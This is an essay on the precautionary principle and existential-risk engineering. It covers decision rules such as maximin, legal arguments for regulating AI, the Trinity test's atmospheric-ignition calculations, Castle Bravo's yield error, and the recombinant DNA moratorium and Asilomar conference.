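# The precautionary principle in engineering near existential risks

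## What the precautionary principle says and when it applies

Under the precautionary principle, a serious threat can justify protective action before anyone has proved that the harm will occur. The principle emerged in environmental and health policy in the 1980s, after regulators had repeatedly waited for proof that came too late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time researchers had established its link to lung disease, much of the harm could no longer be prevented. Governments have since written versions of the principle into treaties on climate, biodiversity, chemicals and the sea.

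Engineers and scientists have also had to apply something like the precautionary principle to their own work, sometimes when the survival of civilisation was at stake. Physicists did so before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, and companies that build the most capable AI models do so now.

Philosophers call a danger on that scale an existential risk. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter for the British government's chief scientific adviser, defines it as a risk of humanity's premature extinction or of the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". According to *Engineering Existential Risks* (Mitcham, 2021), Ord later divided such catastrophes into extinction, collapse without recovery and dystopia without escape. All of these are permanent, so a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would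 fall outside the definition if the survivors rebuilt. A loss that rules out recovery is also called ruin, and even small chances of it add up if people keep taking them.

Few people set out to build something that could end civilisation, but far more do adjacent work, which does not aim at a catastrophic capability but supplies, tests or comes technically close to one. For example, an engineer might write software to design harmless enzymes for washing powder. A program that can predict which changes make a protein more stable or more active could also help someone improve a toxin, and once the engineer publishes the method, anyone can use it.

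Something similar happened in a laboratory in 2001. Beckstead and Ord report that Australian researchers modified mousepox, a virus that is normally not lethal to mice, and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60%, even in mice immune to the original strain. By 2003 a team under Mark Buller had reached 100%, though it also found treatments that protected the animals. Mousepox is not dangerous to people, but it is closely related to smallpox.

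Mitcham complains that engineers tend to present their work as the solution to risks and seldom as the cause, when it is often both. For example, chemical engineers invented Freon, then replaced it after scientists discovered that it damaged the ozone layer.

### The Rio and Wingspread statements

The most quoted wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. These conditions on damage and cost make the demand modest, and states need act only "according to their capabilities". A government that declines to act because the measures are too expensive, rather than because the science is uncertain, does not break the rule.

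Six years later, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for precautionary measures when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established some of the causal links. The harm need not be serious, and the principle itself sets no test of cost. The participants also addressed corporations, scientists and private individuals, whereas the Rio text applies only to states.

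In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) explains that uncertainty is no reason to hold off on precautions under the weak version of the principle, and is a reason to take them under the strong version.

The statements also differ on who bears the burden of proof, the duty to supply evidence. The Rio wording leaves that duty where it was, which in practice often means with whoever alleges the danger. The Wingspread participants moved it to "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means the proponent has to show safety up to some stated threshold, where before the critics had to show danger up to one. The practical dispute is therefore about where the threshold lies. The encyclopedia treats the literal reading as a misconception; it would stop everything, since nobody can prove that a new product will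 never do harm. Moving the burden also forces companies to run tests, because they must make a case for safety before selling a product. If they may sell it until someone proves it dangerous, they have a motive to avoid studying it.

### Choosing an action, weighing evidence, setting a procedure

Much confusion about the principle comes from people using one name for three different tools.

Some versions of the principle are rules for choosing an action. One such rule, formulated by the philosopher Martin Peterson, excludes any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome worse than a set threshold. A developer who followed it would have to reject any design with such a chance, whatever its expected profit, and then choose among the remaining designs on other grounds.

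Other versions set a standard of evidence. Scientists ordinarily treat a false alarm as the worse mistake because it adds an error to the body of knowledge, so they accept missing some real effects. For a regulator, wrongly declaring a poison safe is the more dangerous mistake, so it makes sense to tolerate more false alarms. Toxicologists, for example, take a dose that animals tolerate and divide it, usually by 100, to set a limit for humans. The equivalent for a developer is to assume that a system has a dangerous ability until tests rule it out, and to act on worrying results that would be too weak to publish. Critics object that weighting evidence towards danger will distort what people believe. The usual reply is that a safety factor of 100 is a rule for action, which a toxicologist can apply without believing that humans are 100 times more sensitive than rats.

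A third family prescribes a procedure. The Wingspread participants wanted decisions to be open and democratic, to include the people who might be affected, and to consider the full range of alternatives, "including no action". A developer would have to publish the safety case, let outsiders question it and explain why the project should exist. But the developer could complete every step in good faith and still go ahead with something disastrous, so procedure alone gives little protection against an irreversible mistake.

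### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Maximin is the best-known attempt to turn precaution into an exact rule for action. Under maximin, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The numbers below come from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with labels added to fit a developer's choice. Higher numbers are better.

| | Things go well | Things go badly |
|---|---|---|
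| Hold back | 7 | 6 |
| Go ahead | 15 | 5 |

The worst result of holding back is 6 and the worst result of going ahead is 5, so maximin favours holding back. That gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If things go well 99 times in 100, going ahead is worth 14.90 on average and holding back is worth 6.99, so following maximin looks absurd.

The economist John Harsanyi made this point in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), a critique of the philosopher John Rawls, who had built a theory of justice on the rule. Harsanyi imagines someone in New York with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires taking the dull job, however safe flying is.

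If the 5 in the table is replaced with −10,000, going ahead is still better on average when the chance of things going badly is below about 1 in 1,250, and worse when it is above. A developer who cannot tell whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 gets no help from averages, and maximin no longer looks silly. A rival rule, minimax regret, gives sensible results in both tables. It picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available result is smallest. In the original table, holding back could fall short by 8 and going ahead by only 1, so the rule favours going ahead. In the altered table, going ahead could fall short by 10,006, so it favours holding back. However, minimax regret needs real quantities, while maximin needs only a ranking from better to worse.

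The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004), writing about climate change, proposed to keep maximin for cases like the altered table and drop it elsewhere. He adapted his tests from Rawls. In their fuller form of 2006 there are four:

1. Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care relatively little about gains above the minimum that caution guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
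4. The feared outcomes are realistic.

Existential risks involve unacceptable outcomes, but only some have unknown probabilities. Natural hazards have a track record. Beckstead and Ord calculate that if nature had carried a 1-in-500 chance of extinction per century, humanity would have had less than a 2% chance of lasting the 2,000 centuries it has. Ordinary risk analysis can therefore be applied to asteroids. New technologies have no such record, and surveys are a poor substitute. In a 2012 poll of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 29 replied, and their median estimate was an 8% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly. Beckstead and Ord advised against taking such figures at face value, partly because experts in building AI are not necessarily experts in forecasting its effects.

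The requirement that people care little about the gains is much harder to meet. Gardiner could argue that climate policy met it, because the usual estimate put the cost of stabilising emissions at about 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling had calculated that such a loss would delay a doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062. Giving up a powerful general technology could mean losing far more. Largely because of technology, life expectancy in Britain rose from about 40 to 80 over 150 years, and real incomes grew more than sevenfold. Some defenders reply that no amount of such benefit can outweigh extinction. A less sweeping reply is that most precautions postpone gains rather than destroy them. A six-month check forgoes six months of benefits, which people may well accept for protection against ruin, while a permanent ban forgoes all of them. The same danger can therefore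 meet Gardiner's test for a pause but not for a ban.

The requirement that outcomes be realistic excludes far-fetched ones. Hopster, a philosopher at the University of Twente, notes that other writers call it an "anti-paranoia requirement" or a *de minimis* rule. Neither name specifies how small a probability must be before people may ignore it, a question that particle physicists later had to face.

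Maximin also needs at least one option with a tolerable worst case, and in engineering near existential risks there may be none. If one engineer stops and five competitors carry on, the worst possible outcome is the same, so maximin gives no reason to prefer stopping to continuing. The rule is therefore better suited to a government or an industry that can halt everyone than to a person deciding whether to resign.

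Even with these restrictions, some philosophers think the project is misguided. *There is no core to precaution* replies directly to Gardiner, arguing that precaution consists of many separate practices, like those of navigators, and that no single formula captures them.

Buchak proposes a less extreme rule than maximin, one that gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring good ones. When an option has two possible outcomes, its value is that of the worse outcome plus a fraction of the improvement offered by the better one. That fraction is a function of the better outcome's probability, *p*. A risk-neutral person uses *p* itself, while a cautious person might use *p*². Suppose music school offers a 10% chance of a career worth 10, law school offers a 99% chance of one worth 1, and failure in either is worth nothing. The neutral person scores music at 1.00 and law at 0.99 and picks music.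 The cautious person scores them at 0.10 and 0.98 and picks law, but would switch if success in music were worth about 100. When a decision affects people whose attitude to risk is unknown, such as future generations, Buchak argues for assuming the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could hold. This supports strong precautions while still taking their drawbacks into account. However, the rule requires a value for *p*, and people turned to maximin because they lacked one.

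### Is the principle too vague to use?

Critics say the principle cannot guide anyone. Derek Turner and Lauren Hartzell examined a range of formulations and found all of them ambiguous. They concluded that the principle seems plausible only because it is vague. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong version forbids every option, since inaction has risks too.

Specifying the principle's parts answers the charge that it is vague. In the economist Alan Randall's general form, if evidence stronger than E points to a threat worse than T, we should respond with a remedy more potent than R. The philosopher Daniel Steel uses three similar parts and adds two constraints. The rule must not also condemn the precaution it recommends, and we should choose the cheapest precaution that passes this test.

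Influenza research shows how this could work. Beckstead and Ord describe experiments in which scientists modified H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. A laboratory could have written its rule in advance. T might be a strain that spreads through the air between mammals, E a single positive result in any animal, and R a halt until a second team with no stake in the project has reviewed it. This rule is specific enough to tell whether the laboratory followed it. Under Steel's consistency test, the laboratory would then check whether the halt would itself trigger the rule. Supporters said the experiments helped vaccine development and surveillance, which opponents disputed. If a halt did expose people to a comparable pandemic, the laboratory would need a narrower remedy or a higher standard of evidence.

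The principle can therefore be made precise, but this raises a dispute over who sets E, T and R. Setting them early is important, because a team that already has a striking result has a strong incentive to decide that its threshold was too low.

*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) extends Peterson's proofs that some precise versions of the precautionary principle contradict other reasonable rules of choice. One such version rejects whichever option is more likely to end in catastrophe and, if the chances are equal, rules out neither. If two reactors have the same chance of meltdown but one is more likely to produce cheap power, that one is the common-sense choice, yet the rule treats both as acceptable. Stewart's proof holds even when many probabilities and values cannot be compared, the circumstances in which defenders had hoped to escape Peterson's result. Stewart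 concedes that a defender can drop the clause about ties, but he also proves a conflict for a second version that lacks it. These results count against treating precaution as a complete theory of choice, but much less against a laboratory rule that has a stated trigger and leaves other decisions to other considerations.

### Does international law already require precaution with AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They base this duty partly on the claim that precaution has become a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment. They also claim that the human right to life obliges states to guard against grave threats, even when those threats are uncertain and come from private companies.

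For the first, they point to court decisions and the many treaties that contain the principle. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states' duty of due diligence applies where evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The appeal to human rights also has a practical motive, because human rights courts and monitoring bodies already exist, whereas it might be hard to find a tribunal with the power to hear a claim about AI and precaution alone.

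Druzin and colleagues cite substantial authorities on the other side. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that precaution covers only the environment in general international law. Druzin and colleagues would also like AI developers to carry the burden of proof, because developers know most about their own products. But the International Court of Justice held in 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills, that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that shifting the burden to developers lacks sufficient international support.

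The argument is more convincing as a defence for states that choose to act than as a basis for requiring them to. Trade rulings allow a government to rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion when it restricts a product to protect health, if the opinion comes from qualified and respected sources. A country that limited AI systems on similar grounds could cite those rulings as precedents. Under current law, it would be hard to show that a country that did nothing had breached a duty. Any such duty would fall on the state, and developers would be bound only once their own governments turned it into domestic law.

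## The first atomic bomb test and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

On 16 July 1945 scientists in the New Mexico desert exploded the first atomic bomb, in a test called Trinity. They worked for the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the weapon during the Second World War. Three years earlier a few of them had asked whether such an explosion might ignite the air and kill everything on Earth. Nobody had yet formulated the precautionary principle, but the scientists still had to decide how much evidence of safety to demand and whether to wait for it.

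### Teller's question

Atomic bombs release energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium and plutonium. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, also releases energy, but nuclei repel each other electrically and rarely fuse unless enormous heat drives them together. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller in 1941 that a fission explosion could ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley, including Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski, to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible.

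Teller asked the group what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to set off more, the reaction would spread around the planet.

*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the science journalist Horgan, includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe described what followed. Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other, found it "incredibly unlikely", and quickly convinced Teller. In a Los Alamos National Laboratory scientist's version, Bethe went away, came back an hour later and said "rubbish".

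Compton was harder to reassure. He and Oppenheimer talked at a Michigan lake where Compton was on holiday. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the visit to the summer of 1942, which fits Bethe's account, while Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts it a year later. Compton recalled in his memoirs that both men thought more experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite. Teller recalls in the oral-history archive Web of Stories that Compton used the danger as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb theorists their own laboratory.

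Konopinski took up the problem at Los Alamos, which opened in 1943. In Time's *The Work of Many Men*, Teller credits him with proving that a fusion reaction could not spread through the atmosphere or the ocean under any circumstances.

### What survives from before the test

The written record from those years is thin. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on the subject in 1943, but only references to it have come to light. The best substitute is a 1947 history of the laboratory by David Hawkins, the project's official historian, which describes a calculation from early in the project. The theorists picked the most energetic nitrogen reaction and gave it the highest rate that theory allowed. They then assumed an air temperature of 3 million electronvolts, or about 35 billion degrees. Even then, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. The assumed temperature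 was 100 times that of burning deuterium, and even further above that of a fission bomb.

Nearly everything else known about the wartime check comes from recollections, many recorded decades later, by people who knew how the test had turned out. They also disagree about how sure they had been. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain, and that his only worry at Trinity was a component he had helped design. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that Trinity had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts in July. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time and had a reason to make it look safe by comparison, but he was right about the extrapolation. Wiescher and Langanke note that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the theorists had no experimental basis for calling ignition impossible.

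Just before the explosion, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Bethe took this as a joke to relieve the tension. James Conant, one of the officials overseeing the project, had expected a quick flash. When the light lasted for seconds, he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### The calculation of 1946

The earliest full calculation now available is a report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin completed in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. It stayed secret until the 1970s. Nobody has shown how closely it follows the wartime work, though it resembles the calculation Hawkins describes.

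The three physicists compared two rates. Fusion adds energy to hot air, and radiation carries energy away. They called the ratio of the loss to the gain the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

Above 1, the air cools and the burning dies out. Below 1, it could sustain itself.

To estimate the gain, they needed to know how much energy each fusion releases and how often fusions occur. Two nitrogen nuclei can recombine in several ways. The most dangerous one produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 million electronvolts, so they assumed that every fusion released that much. The rate depends on the nuclei's cross section, the effective target area that each presents to the other. They had no measurements of it, so they used the nuclei's geometric size, as if every pair that touched would fuse. They also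 did a second calculation that reduced the rate at lower energies, using the physicist George Gamow's work on how rarely slow nuclei overcome their mutual repulsion.

The hot region loses energy mainly through its electrons. Fast nuclei transfer energy quickly to other nuclei and more slowly to the much lighter electrons. The electrons emit X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy out of the hot region. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the temperature at which the electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it from the nuclei, and used that temperature to calculate the total loss.

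The energy lost exceeded the energy gained from fusion at every temperature. In relatively cool air, the loss was thousands of times greater, but the margin shrank as the temperature rose because fusion becomes much easier. The smallest calculated safety factor, the ratio of loss to gain, was about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 million electronvolts, or roughly 116 billion degrees.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" called the margin of 1.6 at 10 million electronvolts disquieting, but no bomb could heat enough air to anywhere near that temperature. The alpha particles travel about 57 metres through air, so they would escape a smaller hot region before they could heat it. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 million electronvolts would take more energy than the complete fission of a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium releases. At most about 1% of a fission bomb's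 energy would be available to heat the air, which raises the requirement above 100,000 tonnes. The Trinity bomb released about as much energy as the complete fission of one kilogram, so it fell short by a factor of more than 100 million.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also considers much larger bombs, and warns that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb of the same energy because it loses less of its energy as radiation. However, in a very large fireball, the X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off more energy, which would stop the burning.

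They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but they could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning". Even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres, they wrote, might cause worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work "highly desirable".

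### Worst-case assumptions as a method

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had a stated policy of exaggerating the danger wherever their knowledge was uncertain. Like the toxicologist's safety factor of 100, this is a rule for action. It also makes an argument easier to check, because a critic who doubts the assumed fusion rate has to show that the true rate could be higher, not just that it is uncertain.

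The policy needs a credible upper limit for each unknown. Nuclear theory supplied one here, but it was not absolute, because at certain energies, called resonances, nuclei react much more readily than their size suggests. Bethe separately calculated that even the strongest possible resonance would leave a real bomb many powers of ten short of a chain reaction.

Later measurements confirmed that the assumptions were pessimistic. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to fuse nitrogen and other nuclei. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the true fusion probability was smaller than the geometric one. For security reasons the laboratory did not directly tell the experimenters what the measurements were for, so they had little reason to favour a reassuring answer.

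Exaggerating the listed dangers does not protect against a danger missing from the list. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the 1946 report leaves out the reaction in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radiocarbon, a long-lived radioactive form of carbon. The reaction is irrelevant to ignition, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the share of radiocarbon in the atmosphere.

### Compton's "three in a million"

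The best-known number in the story comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Calculations put the chance slightly lower, and the work continued. Some retellings, including Horgan's, change this to one in three million, a ninth of the risk.

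There are good reasons to doubt the figure. Nautilus notes that many of Compton's quotations in the article repeat his 1956 memoirs almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. He also told Horgan that Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's better ones. If so, Compton had not read the evidence that the project met the limit he supposedly set.

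When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the estimated probability of ignition in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was right about the physics, since the laws of nature either allow nitrogen to burn in this way or they do not. But anyone deciding whether to go ahead in 1945 also had to allow for the chance of a mistake in the calculation. Physicists later included that chance in a formula for collider risks. Teller thought in these terms, describing the wartime assurance as "one in a million" and saying that later measurements and calculations reduced the chance to zero. Bethe had also sounded less certain shortly after the war, when *Time* reported him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely".

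None of the surviving calculations yields a probability. A safety factor of 60 means that energy losses are 60 times energy gains, and converting that to odds would require estimating how often physicists make errors that large. The three-in-a-million figure may therefore be someone's rough expression of confidence, or Buck may have invented it. It would also have been a permissive limit. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

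### Bridgman's complaint and the public answer

In early 1946 the US Navy was preparing to test atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, one of them under water. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won a Nobel Prize later that year for work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe that the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the sea. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he argued that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what will happen far beyond past experience, and that the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, forwarded the letter to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. The letter may have prompted the August report, though only the timing suggests this.

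Taken literally, Bridgman's standard would forbid any experiment that someone could imagine ending in disaster. But Bridgman did not really expect the world to end, and worried more that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had taken such a risk on flimsy evidence. Publishing the evidence would meet that concern.

Bethe (1946) explained in the March *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why an atomic bomb would not ignite the air or water around it. His main argument was that the energies involved were lower than those physicists routinely studied, and that theory had been reliable in that range. He used a comparison with stars only as supporting evidence, because estimates of their internal temperature also depended on theory. The air or water around a bomb reaches about a million degrees, he explained, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star.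 Stars contain the same elements as air and water, yet even at that temperature they take millions or billions of years to consume their fuel. They stay hot because radiation escapes from them so slowly, whereas a small volume of heated water cools almost at once.

He concluded that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins" and that future designs would probably be safe too. But he called a fresh and detailed examination "absolutely essential" before any test of an improved bomb, in effect proposing a precautionary rule.

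Dudley's 1975 article had asked for someone to repeat the calculations on a modern computer. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, published a more general analysis in *Physical Review A*. They worked out the conditions necessary for any self-spreading nuclear explosion and showed that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could meet them under any circumstances. Even if the sea contained twenty times as much deuterium as it does, igniting it would take a 20-million-megaton explosion, 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever detonated. Wood was a protégé of Teller's, so their work was not a fully independent check, but it appeared in a public journal where any physicist could look for mistakes.

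### Castle Bravo

The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. The fuel combined lithium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When neutrons strike lithium-6, they produce tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. The designers had counted on that reaction and treated lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, as almost inert. But fast neutrons also split lithium-7, producing tritium and releasing another neutron. The bomb therefore had much more usable fuel than its designers thought.

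A Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23 was 80 to 90 miles from the explosion. Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* describes how the crew saw what looked like an early sunrise and how, about two hours later, radioactive coral dust began to fall on them as white ash. They had acute radiation sickness when they reached port.

The Bravo designers had tried to predict the most likely yield, which is reasonable when designing a bomb. But to decide how far away people had to stay, the planners needed the highest yield that physics might permit. Under the policy of the 1946 report, they would have assumed that lithium-7 reacted as fast as theory allowed until measurements showed otherwise.

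Some of the same people had already made a large mistake about fusion. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 the Berkeley group thought a fission bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, and later found it very difficult. Unlike the 1954 error, which understated the danger to people nearby, this one exaggerated the danger to the atmosphere. Such errors are a good reason to demand margins far larger than 1.6, and the margin was far larger for any bomb that existed in 1945.

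### Did the wartime check meet a precautionary standard?

The theorists did much of what a precautionary principle would require. They investigated a danger that nobody had shown to be real, put the burden of proof on the claim that the bomb was safe, and assumed the more dangerous case where they were unsure. Bethe also reviewed Teller's idea critically.

As far as the record shows, every reviewer of the ignition calculations belonged to the project, and Konopinski worked with Teller. Wartime secrecy ruled out public criticism and a Wingspread-style process open to the people at risk. It would have been much easier to ask a few cleared physicists from outside the theory group to look for errors, and they could have produced a signed report before the test. There is also no contemporary evidence that anyone had decided in advance what result would stop the work.

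Fear of a German bomb made stopping harder. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer decided at the lake that they had to press ahead and would try to quantify the risk as they went. If Germany was going to explode a bomb anyway, American restraint would not save the atmosphere. Germany had mostly given up by 1942, for practical reasons. Albert Speer, its armaments minister, recalled that he too had asked whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and that the physicist Werner Heisenberg gave him no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the possibility.

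By July 1945 Germany had surrendered, but the war with Japan continued, and Hawkins records that the laboratory treated each month's delay as a loss to the war. The government also wanted a result in time for President Truman's talks with Stalin at Potsdam. Waiting for nitrogen measurements could have delayed the test for a long time, since Oak Ridge did not have its accelerator until the 1950s. Going ahead without them was justified because the bomb was so far from being able to ignite the atmosphere. An outside review of the calculations would have taken much less time, and neither the German threat nor the Potsdam deadline explains why nobody arranged one in the three years after Teller asked his question.

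## The halt on recombinant DNA experiments

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms, such as a frog gene and a plasmid, which is a small loop of bacterial DNA. If a scientist puts the joined loop into a bacterium, the cell copies it each time it divides and may make the protein the foreign gene encodes.

Scientists first reported the recombinant DNA technique in 1972. Two years later, some of its pioneers asked laboratories worldwide to put off part of the work, although it had harmed nobody. Unlike the theorists at Los Alamos, they published their doubts and invited other scientists to examine them.

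Worry about recombinant DNA began with SV40, a monkey tumour virus. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, lectured at a summer school in Sicily on joining its DNA to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that about eighty people then argued until midnight about the hazards of genetic engineering. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire that researchers had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Graduate students in the audience wanted something done, so the conference's two chairs wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to form a committee.

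### What Berg's committee asked laboratories to defer

The committee's eleven members published their answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* in July 1974. They asked scientists to voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

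The committee called for the halt mainly because biologists grew recombinant DNA in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium with strains that live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A new gene might therefore spread through people, animals or plants, and a gene from a tumour virus might make cancer more common. An organism that multiplies is hard to recall once it has escaped, so the committee worried about a mistake that might be impossible to undo, although none of its members predicted human extinction.

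All other work could continue. The committee asked researchers to weigh carefully any plan to put animal DNA into bacteria, because animal cells often contain sequences found in tumour viruses, but it did not ask them to stop. It also did not ask them to avoid combinations of antibiotic resistance that already existed in natural plasmids.

The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the deferral would sacrifice some worthwhile experiments. They wanted it to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. To help meet these conditions, they asked for an international meeting early the next year. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the moratorium.

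### What the Asilomar conference agreed

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, count 155 invited participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day, and on the last day the participants argued over each part and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority wanted most of the research to resume, with safeguards.

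The safeguards rested on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Ordinary hospital laboratory practice, with no eating or smoking |
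| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting animal virus DNA, or random pieces of mammal DNA, into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inward, weakened hosts |
| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts |

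The participants agreed to keep deferring a few experiments, those that would use DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, genes for toxins, or more than 10 litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

The weakened hosts were the conference's main technical idea. Biologists could breed bacteria that were unable to survive outside the laboratory, and use plasmids that could not move into other bacteria. If someone spilled a culture, the bacteria would probably die. Berg and colleagues expected this to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Suppose, for illustration, that one experiment in 1,000 let bacteria escape and that one escape in 1,000 produced survivors. Bacteria would then survive outside the laboratory after one experiment in a million. However, this calculation holds only if the two barriers fail independently, and a laboratory careless enough to spill cultures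 may also use the wrong strain. In their statement, Berg and colleagues therefore told investigators to test a weakened host rigorously before relying on it.

Nobody at Asilomar had measured the risks in the table, and the organisers called such estimates "difficult and intuitive at first". They recommended starting with strict standards and changing them as knowledge improved. If an estimate turned out too high, a laboratory would use more time and equipment than it needed, but could still do its work.

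### From recommendations to rules

A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, met the day after the conference to turn the recommendations into guidelines. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, insisted on a public hearing in February 1976 and issued the guidelines that June. They were stricter than the Asilomar statement, as the NIH acknowledged in *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

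Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes two scales of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12, to EK3. For the upper levels, scientists altered K-12 so that, for example, it needed nutrients scarce in nature and could not tolerate sunlight or bile. They also had to submit data on the altered strain's survival to the NIH. The guidelines set a minimum level on both scales for each kind of experiment.

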